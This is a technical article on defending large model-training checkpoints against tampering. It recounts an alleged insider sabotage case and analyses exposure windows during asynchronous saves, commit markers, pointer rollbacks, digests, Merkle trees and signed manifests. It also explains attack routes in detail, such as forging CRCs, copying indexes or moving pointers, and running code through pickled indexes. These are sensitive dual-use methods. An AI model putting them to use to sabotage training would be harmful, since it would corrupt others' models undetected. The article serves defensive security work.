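The recovery did not show the cause, because the fix had changed the file, the storage path and the permissions at once. A faulty file system would explain the result as well as tampering would. Nobody suspected sabotage at the time.

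If the weights were the altered part, hashing the old shared copy twice would have narrowed down the cause. Different digests would have pointed to unreliable reads. Matching digests that differed from the published file's would have shown that the stored file itself was different, and an engineer could then have compared the values in the two files. A storage fault usually damages particular blocks, so noise in every value with an unchanged norm is hard to explain by accident. This test requires the old copy, so a team that replaces a suspicious file should keep the old one.

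### Restored modification times

The colleagues also allege that an installation script used administrator rights to replace PyTorch files and then restored their modification times, owners and permissions. The reports do not describe the same being done to the encoder.

A common kind of audit checks only files modified since a certain date, so it misses an altered file whose modification time has been restored. A file's owner can set this time to any value with a standard command, so it is no evidence that the contents are unchanged. Linux also records a change time, which it updates whenever someone edits the contents, permissions or modification time. The change time is a better clue because ordinary commands cannot set it directly, but an administrator can falsify it by turning back the machine's clock before making the edit.

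### The claimed backdoor in checkpoints

In October 2024, people were already claiming that the intern had used checkpoints to open a login backdoor, which then triggered further attacks automatically. According to 字母榜, the colleagues repeated this claim in their 2026 statement. Wu also relayed a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern had exploited a flaw in Hugging Face to put destructive code into shared models.

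A checkpoint saved as a pickle file can carry a backdoor, since loading the file can run code, but the reporting on the case describes no checkpoint containing such code. Z Finance lists eight tools that the team reportedly found, and the closest to a checkpoint backdoor is a command channel through temporary files on the shared disk. ByteDance has not publicly confirmed a checkpoint backdoor, and no known court finding supports the claim.

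### Which protections would have helped

The table applies common protections to the three kinds of change in the colleagues' account.

| Protection | Altered encoder weights | Altered cached outputs | Altered PyTorch files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the published original | Detects the change | No published original exists | Detects the change if the team also checks its installed software |
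| Digest recorded when the team stored the file | Detects later changes | Detects later changes, but not outputs from an altered encoder | No effect |
| Write access for the file's owner only | Blocks other users without administrator rights | Same, but does not stop the person who supplies the outputs | Does not stop an administrator |
| Signed checkpoint manifest | Helps only if it also lists the encoder | Helps only if it also lists the outputs | No effect |

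Comparing digests before loading would have caught the alleged weight change in March, if the reference digest was stored where the intern had no write access. A training run's manifest therefore needs to list every file the run reads, including models that never change during training. Otherwise the run can train with a damaged encoder and save checkpoints whose digests and signatures are valid.

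No check on the stored checkpoints would have detected the alleged PyTorch edits, because they changed what the training process computed before any software hashed the result. One edit doubled the gradients while the logs showed normal values. Another occasionally made the optimizer move the weights in the wrong direction.

An edit to the data sampler replaced its fixed random seed with the current time in nanoseconds. The processes no longer agreed on how to divide the data, and no run could reproduce an earlier one. The change would also have made comparisons of old and new losses after a resume unreliable.

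Checks on the installed software would have had a better chance of detecting the tampering. Python packages normally come with a list of their files' digests. An administrator can rewrite the installed list, so the reference copy has to be kept elsewhere. Comparing the machines with one another would also have helped, because they should all run identical PyTorch files. According to the colleagues, 99 machines would often behave normally while one did not.

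One of the alleged scripts replaced invalid numbers in the weights with zeros during loading, so that a ruined model could go on training for days. The stored file would still have matched its correct digest, even though the run used different values. Checkpoint verification should therefore run in a separate, verified environment, and the training job's own software needs checking before it loads anything.

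## Tracing the asynchronous write and its points of exposure

An asynchronous write pauses training for only a second or two, but the saved copy can take several minutes to reach storage. PyTorch's standard writer doesn't compute a cryptographic digest of the copy, so if someone changes it before it reaches storage, the stored file will look as if the run had produced it.

The example here is one of the 6.33 GB shards of the 405-billion-parameter checkpoint from the first section. Its writer copies the shard from the GPU to host memory, turns it into a file, sometimes stores the file temporarily on a local disk, and uploads it. Once all 1,024 writers have finished, one process marks the checkpoint complete and the training software updates the pointer to the latest checkpoint.

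### The copy in host memory

PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) puts the staging buffer in host memory by default. In *6x faster Async Checkpointing in PyTorch, using Cached Plans, no GIL contention* (2025), Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues measured a 0.78-second pause for the copy from the GPU when training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,856 GPUs.

DataStates-LLM, the system built by Maurya and colleagues, avoids most of that pause. The weights and optimizer state don't change while a training step runs the model and computes the gradients, so the software copies them during that time and delays the update that follows if the copy is late. It also starts writing the first pieces to storage before the last ones have left the GPU, and reuses the buffer space. The buffer may therefore never hold the whole shard at once, so a defender would have to hash the pieces as they arrive.

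At this stage, any code inside the training process, including its loaded libraries, can change the shard. An administrator of the machine can too, and another process under the same account often can, depending on how strictly the machine separates processes.

PyTorch's default settings put the buffer in shared memory, so a separate writer process can read it without making another copy. *Multiprocessing Technical Notes*, a page of PyTorch's wiki, explains that shared memory on Unix systems can appear as a file under /dev/shm. A process with write permission to that file can alter the shard with ordinary file operations. Containers normally have their own /dev/shm, but on some clusters they share the host's.

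According to PyTorch, one of its sharing methods can leave these files on the machine after a crash. A leftover file is mainly a theft risk, unless the recovery software restarts from it.

### Turning the copy into a file

The background work can run in a thread of the training process, PyTorch's default, or in a separate process. Engineers usually choose a separate process for speed, because threads in the same Python process compete for the global interpreter lock. A separate process could also improve security if it ran under its own account and only it had the storage credentials, but it normally inherits the account and credentials of the process that started it.

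NVIDIA's *Async Checkpointing* describes using either a temporary or a persistent writer process. An attacker who takes over a persistent writer can alter every later checkpoint. A temporary writer limits that risk, but it starts as a copy of the training process, so it includes any changes the attacker has made there.

Before writing, each process sends a plan to a coordinator, which removes duplicates and assigns what each process will save. Wright and colleagues mention that the processes pickle and unpickle the messages they exchange. A compromised machine might therefore be able to run code in the coordinator, the process that later writes the index for the whole checkpoint.

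The writer then packs the tensors into a ZIP-based archive. The file contains more than the raw numbers, so a digest of the tensors in memory won't match a digest of the file. To compare the two, an engineer has to decide which bytes to hash.

A weaker check exists from this point on. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the save function stores a CRC-32, a 4-byte checksum, with each record in the archive. A CRC is good at catching accidental damage, but an attacker can compute a new one for the altered data. PyTorch can also load files that lack valid CRCs, so a successful load doesn't show that the checksums match.

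### Local disk and upload

Some systems write the file to a local disk before uploading it. Kubeflow Trainer runs training jobs on Kubernetes, which groups containers into units called pods. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes how each pod saves to a temporary volume on its machine's disk, moves the finished checkpoint to a staging directory, and uploads it to S3 in a background thread. Kubernetes deletes the volume when the pod ends.

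Any process in the pod with write permission to the volume can alter the files, and so can the machine's administrators. The pod also holds the S3 credentials in environment variables, where the training code and every library it loads can read them. A malicious library could copy the credentials for use long after the pod is gone.

S3 accepts at most 5 GB in one ordinary upload request, so the example shard needs a multipart upload. At 64 MB per part, the writer sends 99 parts. The object appears under its name only after the writer sends a request to assemble them.

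Until the writer completes a multipart upload to S3, someone with suitable credentials and the upload's ID can replace a part by uploading another with the same part number. S3 returns an identifier called an ETag for each part, and the writer has to list these ETags in its final request. A replaced part would normally have a different ETag, so the request should fail. An attacker with permission to overwrite objects would find it easier to wait for the upload to finish and replace the whole shard.

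S3 can also store checksums. If someone copies an object that has none, AWS calculates a CRC-64 for the new copy. S3 can store a SHA-256 digest instead, but even that covers only the bytes the writer sent, so if someone altered the shard in the staging buffer, the checksum will match the altered version.

The connection also needs protection. Red Hat warns against switching off certificate verification in production, because an interceptor could then read the data and credentials. The interceptor might also be able to alter the shard on its way to storage.

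### How long the shard is exposed

At an assumed 500 MB/s, the 6.33 GB shard takes about 13 seconds to upload. If all 1,024 writers uploaded at that speed at once, the storage would have to absorb 512 GB/s. The Lustre file system in Maurya and colleagues' tests has a peak of 650 GB/s, so the assumption is realistic only for very fast storage. Red Hat measured uploads of 68 MB/s in tests of one common way to shard a model. At that speed, the shard would take 93 seconds.

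A cache can lengthen the exposure further. Suppose the eight writers on a machine save 50.6 GB to a local cache, which then drains to storage at 200 MB/s. Emptying the cache takes 253 seconds. If the shards leave one after another, the first leaves the cache after 32 seconds, but the last stays there for the full 253.

| Data and speed | Time until the last byte leaves | Share of a 45-minute save interval | Share of a 5-minute save interval |
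|---|---|---|---|
| One shard at 500 MB/s | 13 s | 0.5% | 4% |
| One shard at 68 MB/s | 93 s | 3% | 31% |
| Cache with eight shards at 200 MB/s | 253 s | 9% | 84% |

Thirteen seconds is too short for a person to react but long enough for a script that waits for the file to appear. The opportunity recurs with every save, so it would have arisen 523 times in Lablup's run.

Training speed is a poor guide to how long a checkpoint is exposed while it is being saved. In tests with a 405-billion-parameter model on 432 GPUs, PyTorch reduced the time each save delayed training from 18.5 to 1.5 seconds, but the total time to save a checkpoint to Google's object store rose slightly, from about 126 to 135 seconds. Saving to local storage took about 47 seconds but left the files on the training machines.

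Other improvements do shorten the exposure. Wright and colleagues reduced the background work from about 436 to 67 seconds, largely by reusing the plans from the previous save. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DataStates-LLM moved one process's data from host memory to files in 3.8 seconds, while DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, took 16.1 seconds. Defenders comparing systems should look at the time until the data reach storage, which vendors advertise less often than the pause in training.

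The most important period to protect is before a digest exists, because no later check can detect tampering that happened then. If the software hashes the file only after the upload, this period includes all the time the checkpoint waits in the buffer or cache. Hashing at capture, which the next section explains, shortens it to little more than the time needed to copy the data from the GPU.

### Commit markers

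A shard in storage isn't usable until the rest of the checkpoint has arrived. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem*, version 2.7, the final steps are:

1. Each process writes its shard and forces it onto disk.
2. The coordinator writes the index to a temporary file, .metadata.tmp, and forces that onto disk too.
3. It deletes any older index in the directory.
4. It renames the temporary file to .metadata, which makes the checkpoint complete.

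For each piece of data, the index records a file name, a starting position and a length, but no digest. Anyone who can write to the directory can perform step 4 just as well as the coordinator.

This sequence is vulnerable when a run saves the same step twice, which can happen after a rollback. By default, PyTorch overwrites the old checkpoint and only logs a warning. According to the 2.7 code, this default will change, but the documentation still listed it in July 2026. The old index stays in place while the new shards replace the old ones. If one machine fails before it opens its files and the others finish, the directory contains a mixture of two saves that looks complete. The mixture could load without an error as long as the file layout hasn't changed.

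Other systems mark completion differently. Orbax, Google's checkpoint library for the JAX framework, writes to a temporary directory and can then rename it, so the final name shows that the save finished. NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel marks the directory when a save starts and removes the marker when the checkpoint is complete. When resuming, it ignores marked directories, and it stops with an error if an engineer explicitly asks for one.

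In PyTorch, an attacker can hide a good checkpoint by deleting its marker file. In NeMo AutoModel, the attacker would add a marker instead, and the software might then delete the checkpoint. It deletes a marked directory when the run next saves that step, and also during clean-up if the engineer has limited how many recent checkpoints to keep.

NeMo AutoModel never overwrites a published checkpoint. If a rerun reaches a step that already has one, the save fails. This rule avoids the mixed checkpoints described above, but it applies only to NeMo AutoModel's own saving code. Any other program with write permission can still change the files.

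The in-progress marker isn't available on object storage. The weights and optimizer state go to the object store, while the random-number state, the data position and the latest pointer stay on the training side. A defender therefore has two places to protect, and a strict bucket policy covers only the object store.

### The latest pointer

In an asynchronous save, the pointer often lags behind the data. NeMo AutoModel publishes a finished checkpoint only at the next save or at a clean shutdown. The Kempner Institute's KempnerForge likewise moves its link only at the next save or at an explicit wait in the code.

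With saves every 45 minutes, a checkpoint that finished uploading after 13 seconds can wait more than 44 minutes before a restarting job would use it. If the job crashes during the wait, NeMo AutoModel goes back to the previous published checkpoint, even though the newer files are complete. The delay gives an attacker more time to alter the shards before their first use, but it also gives a defender time to check them before publication.

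Some pointers are plain text. An older copy of Megatron-LM's code, hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), reads the step number from a file called latest_checkpointed_iteration.txt. Another revision of ORNL's copy compares the numbers that all the processes have read and, if they differ, prints a warning and uses the highest. A falsely high number on one machine could therefore redirect the whole run to another checkpoint, if that checkpoint exists, while a falsely low one would have no effect.

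### What an engineer sees at the resume

A half-written checkpoint is usually easy to detect. If the index is missing, KempnerForge falls back to an older checkpoint, and if a shard is missing or cut short, loading normally fails. A mixed checkpoint is harder to detect because it may load without an error and show up only as an odd loss curve, if at all.

Kubeflow Trainer tries to save one more checkpoint when Kubernetes tells a pod to stop. Red Hat notes that the default grace period can be too short to finish saving a very large model, leaving the checkpoint incomplete. When training restarts, the software resumes from the latest valid checkpoint. An operator should find out what "valid" means here, because a check only for missing files would accept altered weights.

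A forged commit marker is harder to spot. The layout of a checkpoint rarely changes between saves, so an attacker could copy the index from an older checkpoint into a directory of altered shards, and the resume log would look normal. An investigator can check whether the training log contains a successful save for that step, and whether the path recorded in PyTorch's index matches the checkpoint's directory. A copied index still contains the old path unless the attacker has edited it. The loader in PyTorch 2.7 doesn't compare the two paths.

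Opening a forged index can run malicious code. The 2.7 loader restricts what the tensor files can do, but it reads the index with Python's unrestricted pickle function. Every process reads the index at a resume, so the code in that one small file would run in all 1,024 of them. An investigator should examine a suspicious index in an isolated environment, and a digest check has to cover the index as well as the shards.

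A redirected latest pointer looks like an ordinary restart from an older step. The run repeats some work, the loss follows its earlier path, and an engineer may assume that the last save failed. Asynchronous publication makes that assumption more plausible, because the run often does lose its newest checkpoint after a crash. If a crash did interrupt the save in NeMo AutoModel, the newer directory should still have its in-progress marker. If the marker is absent but the pointer refers to an older checkpoint, someone or something has moved the pointer.

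What happens next depends on whether the run can overwrite existing checkpoints. In NeMo AutoModel, the run soon reaches a step it has already saved and published, and the save fails with an error. A hidden rollback therefore tends to be discovered within about one save interval, unless the attacker has also removed or marked the newer directories. With PyTorch's default, the run overwrites the newer checkpoints one by one, which erases the evidence of the rollback except for warnings in the log.

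If the pointer leads to a missing checkpoint, some software restarts training from scratch. Megatron Bridge, an NVIDIA training library, continues with random weights by default, although it has a setting that stops the job instead. A language model that chooses among 128,000 possible tokens (pieces of text) would then start at a loss of about 11.8. Anyone watching would notice at once, but an unattended job could waste a night of computing time.

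### An exposure table for a specific run

The entries below describe the example shard with PyTorch's default writer, an optional local disk and an upload to S3. Engineers can replace them with details of their own runs. Under "who can write", it helps to name specific accounts and credentials, because a general entry such as "the training job" can hide a shared account or a key that dozens of people can read.

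| Step | Location | Who can write | Duration | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from the GPU | GPU and host memory | Training process, machine administrators, often other processes under the same account | 1 to 2 s | None |
| Wait in the staging buffer | Host memory, possibly a file under /dev/shm | The same, plus a separate writer process if there is one | 13 s to several minutes | None |
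| Conversion to a file | Writer thread or process | The same, including any library the writer loads | Overlaps with the wait | CRC-32 per record, not required for loading |
| Local copy, if used | Disk of the training machine | Processes with access to the volume, machine administrators | Until clean-up or the end of the pod | None beyond the CRC-32 |
| Upload | Network and unfinished multipart upload | Holders of the S3 credentials, or an interceptor if certificate verification is off | 13 s at 500 MB/s, 93 s at 68 MB/s | Encrypted connection, ETag and checksum per part |
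| Stored shard | Object store | Holders of credentials that allow overwriting, storage administrators | Until deletion | Storage checksum, which a new upload replaces |
| Commit marker | Index file beside the shards | Anyone who can write to the checkpoint's location | Until deletion | The file exists and loads |
| Latest pointer | Link or text file beside the checkpoints | Anyone who can write to that location | Until the next published save | The target exists |

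## Hashing each shard at capture and naming it by its digest

PyTorch's standard save has no check that would catch someone deliberately editing a shard on its way to storage. A writer can add one by computing a digest as soon as the shard has left the GPU and storing the data under that digest. For the 405-billion-parameter example, this takes each writer about three seconds per save. A loader that recomputes the digest will detect any later change to the shard, as long as the attacker can't also replace the recorded digest.

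### Names that depend on the contents

Content addressing names each file by the digest of its contents, so an altered file no longer matches its name. A path such as step_2000/shard_0017, by contrast, stays the same whatever the file contains. The manifest lists the digest of each shard. A loader looks up the digest, fetches the object with that name, hashes what it receives and stops if the result differs.

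In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) recommend storage that names data by its digest for large collections of models, and write that it makes tampering immediately detectable. That is true only if the loader recomputes the digest and compares it with the name. An ordinary file system or object store accepts any bytes under any name, so an attacker can put altered weights under the old digest, and a loader that doesn't check will load them.

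Content addressing also prevents the mixed checkpoints that PyTorch can leave when a run saves the same step twice. The new shards have new digests and therefore new names, so they don't overwrite the old ones. If a machine fails during the second save, the old manifest still describes a complete checkpoint, and the new files are unused.

People often choose content addressing because it stores identical data only once. This saves little space here because training changes almost every weight between checkpoints, but it helps with files that never change, such as a frozen text encoder, because every manifest can list the same digest. Clean-up software must then check that no remaining manifest lists an object before deleting it.

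The latest pointer can contain the digest of a manifest instead of a step number. A loader can then check the manifest against the pointer and every shard against the manifest. This doesn't prevent a rollback, because an older checkpoint's digests also match.

With an object store, the writer has to name the object when the upload starts. It can hash the whole shard first, which delays the upload by three seconds, or store the shard as many small objects, each named by its own digest. Hashing a 64 MiB piece takes about 0.03 seconds, and the writer can start uploading one piece while it hashes the next.

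### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree combines many digests into one. The software cuts the data into blocks and hashes each block. It then joins neighbouring digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains. If H is the hash function and | means joining two values end to end, four blocks give this tree:

```
                 root = H(n1 | n2)
                /                 \
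        n1 = H(a | b)         n2 = H(c | d)
         /        \            /        \
    a = H(A)   b = H(B)   c = H(C)   d = H(D)
        |          |          |          |
     block A    block B    block C    block D
```

Changing one bit of block C changes c, n2 and the root. To check block C without reading the other blocks, a loader needs the root from a source it trusts, plus d and n1. It computes c from the block, n2 from c and d, and the root from n1 and n2. The extra digests, here d and n1, are called a proof. They can come from an untrusted source, because false ones would produce a root that doesn't match the trusted one. The proof grows by one digest each time the number of blocks doubles.

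Everyone who computes the root has to build the tree the same way, so the manifest should record the hash function, the block size, the exact length of the data and the rule for levels with an odd number of digests. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system that hashes models in GPU memory, adds a padding node at such levels. Blocks and pairs of digests should get different prefixes before hashing. Otherwise an attacker could present the 64 bytes of a | b as a block of data and still get the right root.

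### Digests for a 6.48 TB checkpoint

Treating the example checkpoint as one long file and cutting it into 64 MiB blocks gives about 96,560 blocks. Their digests, at 32 bytes each, take up about 3.1 MB, or about a two-millionth of the data. The proof for any one block has 17 digests, or 544 bytes, because 2¹⁷ is the first power of two above 96,560.

In practice, each writer splits its own 6.33 GB shard into 95 blocks, the last only partly full, which makes 97,280 blocks in all. The proof still has 17 digests, seven for the levels within the shard and ten for the levels that join the 1,024 shards.

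The manifest needs to contain only the overall root and the 1,024 shard roots. Each shard's 95 block digests take up about 3 KB and can be stored beside the shard without further protection, since a loader can check that they hash to the shard's root.

When a check fails, an engineer can use block digests to find which 64 MiB block is wrong and fetch only that block from another copy. An investigator can also see whether the damage is in one place, as after many storage faults, or spread through the whole shard. When a run resumes on a different number of GPUs and each process needs only pieces of several shards, the process can verify just the blocks it reads.

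Smaller blocks locate damage more precisely but produce more digests. Sentry uses blocks of 8,192 bytes so that thousands of GPU threads can each hash one. For the example checkpoint, this would produce about 791 million digests, which would take up 25 GB. But because 8,192 of these blocks make exactly 64 MiB, the software can discard the lower levels of the tree and keep one digest for every 64 MiB. Anyone checking the data later has to rebuild those levels in the same way.

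### One stream or 1,024 writers

SHA-256 processes a file 64 bytes at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processor cores can't speed up a single stream. At 2 GB/s, hashing 6.48 TB in one stream takes 54 minutes. The run in the first section should save every 45 minutes, so the hashing would fall further behind with each checkpoint. If the 1,024 writers each hash their own shard at 2 GB/s, they finish in about 3.2 seconds.

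Current processors reach roughly this speed. eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) reports that, for long messages, one core of a 2023 Intel laptop processor took 2.05 clock cycles per byte with SHA-256 and 1.72 with BLAKE3, a newer hash function. The table uses an assumed clock speed of 4 GHz for this core. *openssl_dp-st*, a benchmark result that a user posted online, gives 25.87 GB/s for SHA-256 on a 16-core AMD server processor, or about 1.6 GB/s per core with all cores busy.

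| Hash function and core | Speed | Whole checkpoint in one stream | One shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3, laptop core | 2.3 GB/s | 46 min | 2.7 s |
| SHA-256, laptop core | 1.95 GB/s | 55 min | 3.2 s |
| SHA-256, server core | 1.6 GB/s | 67 min | 3.9 s |
| SHA3-256, laptop core | 0.62 GB/s | 2.9 h | 10 s |

BLAKE3 saves about half a second per shard compared with SHA-256 on the same core, which hardly matters when the upload takes 13 seconds or more. BLAKE3 can use several cores for one file because it hashes the file as a tree, but a Merkle tree of SHA-256 digests can do the same. SHA-256 is more convenient for a run that may later hash on its GPUs, because NVIDIA's cryptography library for GPUs lists SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, but not BLAKE3.

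The speed of SHA-256 depends heavily on special processor instructions. CryptoHives' *Windows X64 AMD Ryzen 5 7600X Hash Benchmarks* reports that these instructions make the hash about 4.5 times faster than software alone. Without them, the laptop core in the table would need about 15 seconds per shard. The hash is therefore worth timing on the training machines, with the library the writer will use.

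Hashing also competes with training for memory bandwidth. Eight writers, each hashing at 2 GB/s, together read 16 GB/s from host memory, about a sixth of the 100 GB/s that Spoczynski and Melara consider typical for a CPU. This lasts three seconds per save, so it wouldn't noticeably slow most runs. Python's standard hashing library releases the global interpreter lock while it hashes large buffers, so a hashing thread doesn't hold up the training thread.

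### When to compute the digest

Because a digest can't reveal earlier changes, the moment of hashing determines which changes go unnoticed.

| When the software hashes | What it reads | Changes it would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copy leaves the GPU | Tensors in GPU memory | Changes made before the save |
| In the staging buffer, before writing | Copy in host memory | The above, plus changes during the copy and until hashing |
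| After writing to a local disk | Finished file | The above, plus changes in the buffer, by the writer process and on the disk |
| After the upload | Stored object | The above, plus changes during the upload and in storage until hashing |

Hashing on the GPU leaves the least time for tampering. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry partly because hashing on a CPU can take nearly as long as saving. GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, took 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function. Building a SHA-256 Merkle tree on an NVIDIA A100 GPU was up to 52 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. If the CPU hashed about 2 GB/s, the GPU hashed roughly 100 GB/s and would take 0.06 seconds to hash the example shard. NVIDIA advertises hundreds to thousands of GB/s for its own library.

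Sentry's largest reported speed-up for Merkle trees is 269 times, with SHA-3, which lacks the processor instructions that help SHA-256 on the CPU. The CPU in the comparison had 64 cores but hashed the model in one stream. Splitting the SHA-256 work across those cores would have closed much of the gap. A training run whose writers already hash in parallel would therefore save only seconds per checkpoint by moving the hashing to the GPU, and its main reason to move would be security.

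GPU memory is usually scarce during training. The simplest version of Gan and Ghodsi's method first copies all the tensors into one contiguous region, which takes an extra 8.6 GB for the 8.6 GB model. A version that hashes the tensors in place needs only 54 MB extra. In either case, hashing must finish before the next optimizer update changes the weights.

Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which adds up the digests of all blocks instead of combining them in a tree. The total is easy to update when only a few blocks change, but nearly every block of a checkpoint changes between saves. Sentry's sums are 64 bytes long, and sums of this kind must be much longer than an ordinary digest to withstand an attacker who can vary many blocks at once. The Merkle tree is therefore safer for checkpoints.

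A digest of the tensors on the GPU won't match a digest of the packaged file, so the manifest can include both. A tensor digest should cover the number format and shape as well as the raw bytes, because the same bytes can represent different tensors. The manifest should also tie each digest to the tensor's name, or an attacker could swap two tensors of the same shape. The file digest is still needed because the packaging can contain a pickle.

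For many runs, it is more practical to hash the shard in the staging buffer. The writer can turn the shard into a file in memory, hash each block of that file and then send the file to storage. If someone alters a block after it is hashed, the stored data won't match the manifest. Systems like DataStates-LLM, which send pieces of the shard to storage as they arrive from the GPU, can hash complete blocks in any order and assemble the hash tree at the end. With a single SHA-256 stream, they would have to wait for the pieces in sequence.

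Spoczynski and Melara's sample code for saving a checkpoint writes the file, then reopens it and hashes what it reads. If another process edits the file between these two steps, the code records the digest of the edited version and can even sign it. Hashing the bytes before they reach the disk avoids this.

Hashing the shard again after the upload is still worthwhile if the software compares the result with the first digest. A mismatch means the data changed in between, by accident or on purpose, and the software can save the shard again while the training machine still has a good copy.

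### Why a checksum is not enough

The CRC-32 in PyTorch's files and the CRC-64 that Amazon S3 can attach to an object are good at detecting accidental damage. Random damage has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing a CRC-32, and a far smaller chance of passing a CRC-64.

An attacker can alter a shard so that it still matches its stored CRC. Flipping a particular bit always changes the CRC in the same way, whatever the other bits are, so the attacker can work out which further bits to flip to restore the original CRC. For a CRC-64, a few dozen flips are enough, and they could all be in the least significant bits of weights, where they would barely affect the model. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

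The reference digest has to come from the writer, because the storage system computes a new checksum whenever someone overwrites a shard. Using SHA-256 inside the storage system would therefore solve only part of the problem.

*A Practitioner's Guide*, from the object storage vendor MinIO, presents the company's automatic detection of damaged data as a replacement for a separate integrity pipeline. It also recommends recording SHA-256 checksums when writing a checkpoint and validating them before resuming. That advice is sound, but the guide puts the list of expected shards in metadata.json, beside the shards. If the digests go into the same file, anyone who can overwrite the whole checkpoint can replace the digests too.

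### Digests against accidental damage

*Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS* (Jeon, November 2025) tested SHA-256 digests on deliberately damaged checkpoints. The tests used one Mac and artificial checkpoints with only 128 KB of model data and 64 KB of optimizer state. Before loading a checkpoint, the software checked that the files opened, that the tensors had the right shapes and no invalid numbers, and that the digests of the tensors and files matched.

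| Damage | Checkpoints | Detected by any check | File digest | Tensor digest | Load error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits | 400 | 400 | 400 | 387 | 7 |
| Range overwritten with zeros | 400 | 399 | 399 | 370 | 29 |
| File cut short | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| None | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jeon doesn't explain the one miss, but most likely the overwritten range already contained zeros, so the overwrite didn't change the file. The row for shortened files contains zeros because those files fail to load, which leaves the later checks nothing to examine. Hashing the whole file before loading it would detect the change, and that order is also safer for files that may contain a pickle.

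The tensor digests missed 13 of the 400 files with flipped bits. At most seven of those failed to load, so at least six damaged files loaded with correct tensors, presumably because the flipped bits were in the packaging. Such damage is harmless when accidental, but an attacker could use the same space for something else, which is another reason to hash the whole file.

The median save took 2.47 milliseconds when the software simply wrote the files, 3.87 milliseconds (56.5 percent longer) when it also forced each file onto disk, and 4.55 milliseconds (84.2 percent longer) when it forced the directory entry onto disk as well. The increases reflect time spent waiting for the disk, not hashing. Hashing 192 KB at 2 GB/s takes about 0.1 milliseconds.

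Jeon also interrupted 430 simple saves, and none left a usable checkpoint. The crashes came before the final commit record, so no complete checkpoint could have existed. Jeon did not crash-test the two more careful methods, and the simulated crashes all stopped the program without cutting the power.

The results support using digests against ordinary damage, although the example checkpoint is about 34 million times larger than those in the test. The test didn't measure protection against an attacker. Jeon's software stores the file digests in a manifest and the manifest's digest in a commit file, all in the same directory as the data. Someone who can write there could change a weight, recompute the affected digests and pass every check.

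### Where the trusted digest comes from

A Merkle tree reduces protecting 6.48 TB of data to protecting a 32-byte root. People and programs that can alter the shards must not be able to change the root. One option is to store it on a separate system, in a log to which the training job can only add entries. The roots of all 523 checkpoints in Lablup's run would take up less than 17 KB. The manifest also has to be signed so that a loader can check who vouches for the root.

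Even a well-protected root can't reveal changes that a compromised machine or silent data corruption made before the software hashed the shard. Some runs train many identical copies of the model in parallel, and Spoczynski and Melara suggest comparing the hashes of copies on different GPUs. Two machines that should have the same weights could each hash them just before a save, and a difference would show that at least one machine was faulty or compromised. The comparison requires copies that match bit for bit. It often can't cover the optimizer state, because many runs divide that among the machines. It would also miss a change that had already reached every copy, for example through altered gradients.

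## Signing the manifest when the checkpoint is written

Signing the manifest is another way to protect the reference digests. The manifest can then stay beside the shards, even in storage an attacker can write to. The loader needs only a trusted copy of the public key, which can stay the same for the whole run, whereas a protected list of digests grows with every save.

A signature also records who approved the data. The board of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025. This guidance treats a signature as a claim by a named identity, for instance that a model has a certain digest. Before checking the signature, whoever loads the model decides whether to trust that identity. The claim can still be false, for instance if an attacker has compromised the signing system, a risk Fogel and colleagues note.

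### What the signature should cover

The signature should cover a short record containing the manifest's root digest and some facts about the save. Suppose a run saves checkpoint A at step 1,000, B at step 2,000 and C at step 3,000. The table shows the record for C.

| Field | Value for C | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest root | Root of the digests of all C's shards | Replace C's shards or mix them with B's |
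| Run identity | Random value drawn at the start of the run | Substitute step 3,000 of another run that uses the same key |
| Record number | 3 | Confuse C with a later save of the same step |
| Step number | 3,000 | Pass A off as the checkpoint for step 3,000 |
| Digest of the previous record | Digest of B's record | Remove or replace B's record without leaving a gap |
| Code and configuration digests | Digests of the approved code and settings | Resume C with other code or another learning rate |
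| Time | When the signer signed the record | Hide that the newest available record is hours old |

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that uses a similar chain. The system signs a record of every training step so that outsiders can check which data a model learned from. The first record holds a one-time random value, the time, the configuration, and digests of the initial state and the training function. Each later record contains the digest of the one before it. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the system added up to 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use, which is far more overhead than signing once per checkpoint.

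Device updates already use something like the record number. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from the IETF, the main internet standards body, requires a number that rises with each version, so that nobody can return a device to old firmware against its owner's policy. A training run can't use the step count as its record number, because the count drops whenever engineers go back to an older checkpoint. If the run returns to B and trains again, it saves a second genuine checkpoint for step 3,000, and an attacker may want the first one loaded instead.

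The time should come from the signer's clock, since an administrator can change the clock on a training machine. The code digest should come from the approved build, because a compromised machine could report the expected digest while running different code. Even then, the digest identifies only the code the run was meant to use.

### Mixed shards and rollbacks

Suppose each checkpoint has two shards and the software signs every shard separately. An attacker can then replace checkpoint C's second shard with checkpoint B's. Both signatures are still valid, so the run resumes with half its state a thousand steps behind the other half. The *Security* page of The Update Framework (TUF), a design for securing software updates, lists this as a mix-and-match attack. Adding the step number to each shard's signature would block this swap, but not a swap between two saves of the same step. One signature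 over the manifest root blocks both because it covers a single combination of shards.

Rollbacks are harder to stop because the attacker can use a genuine checkpoint. Someone with write access moves the latest pointer to A and deletes B and C. A's record has the right run identity, a matching step number and a valid signature. Because the record was signed at step 1,000, it can't show that later checkpoints exist. According to *Rollbaccine* (2025), which deals with disk rollbacks, a program recovering from a crash can't distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash. Training runs usually load checkpoints during such a recovery.

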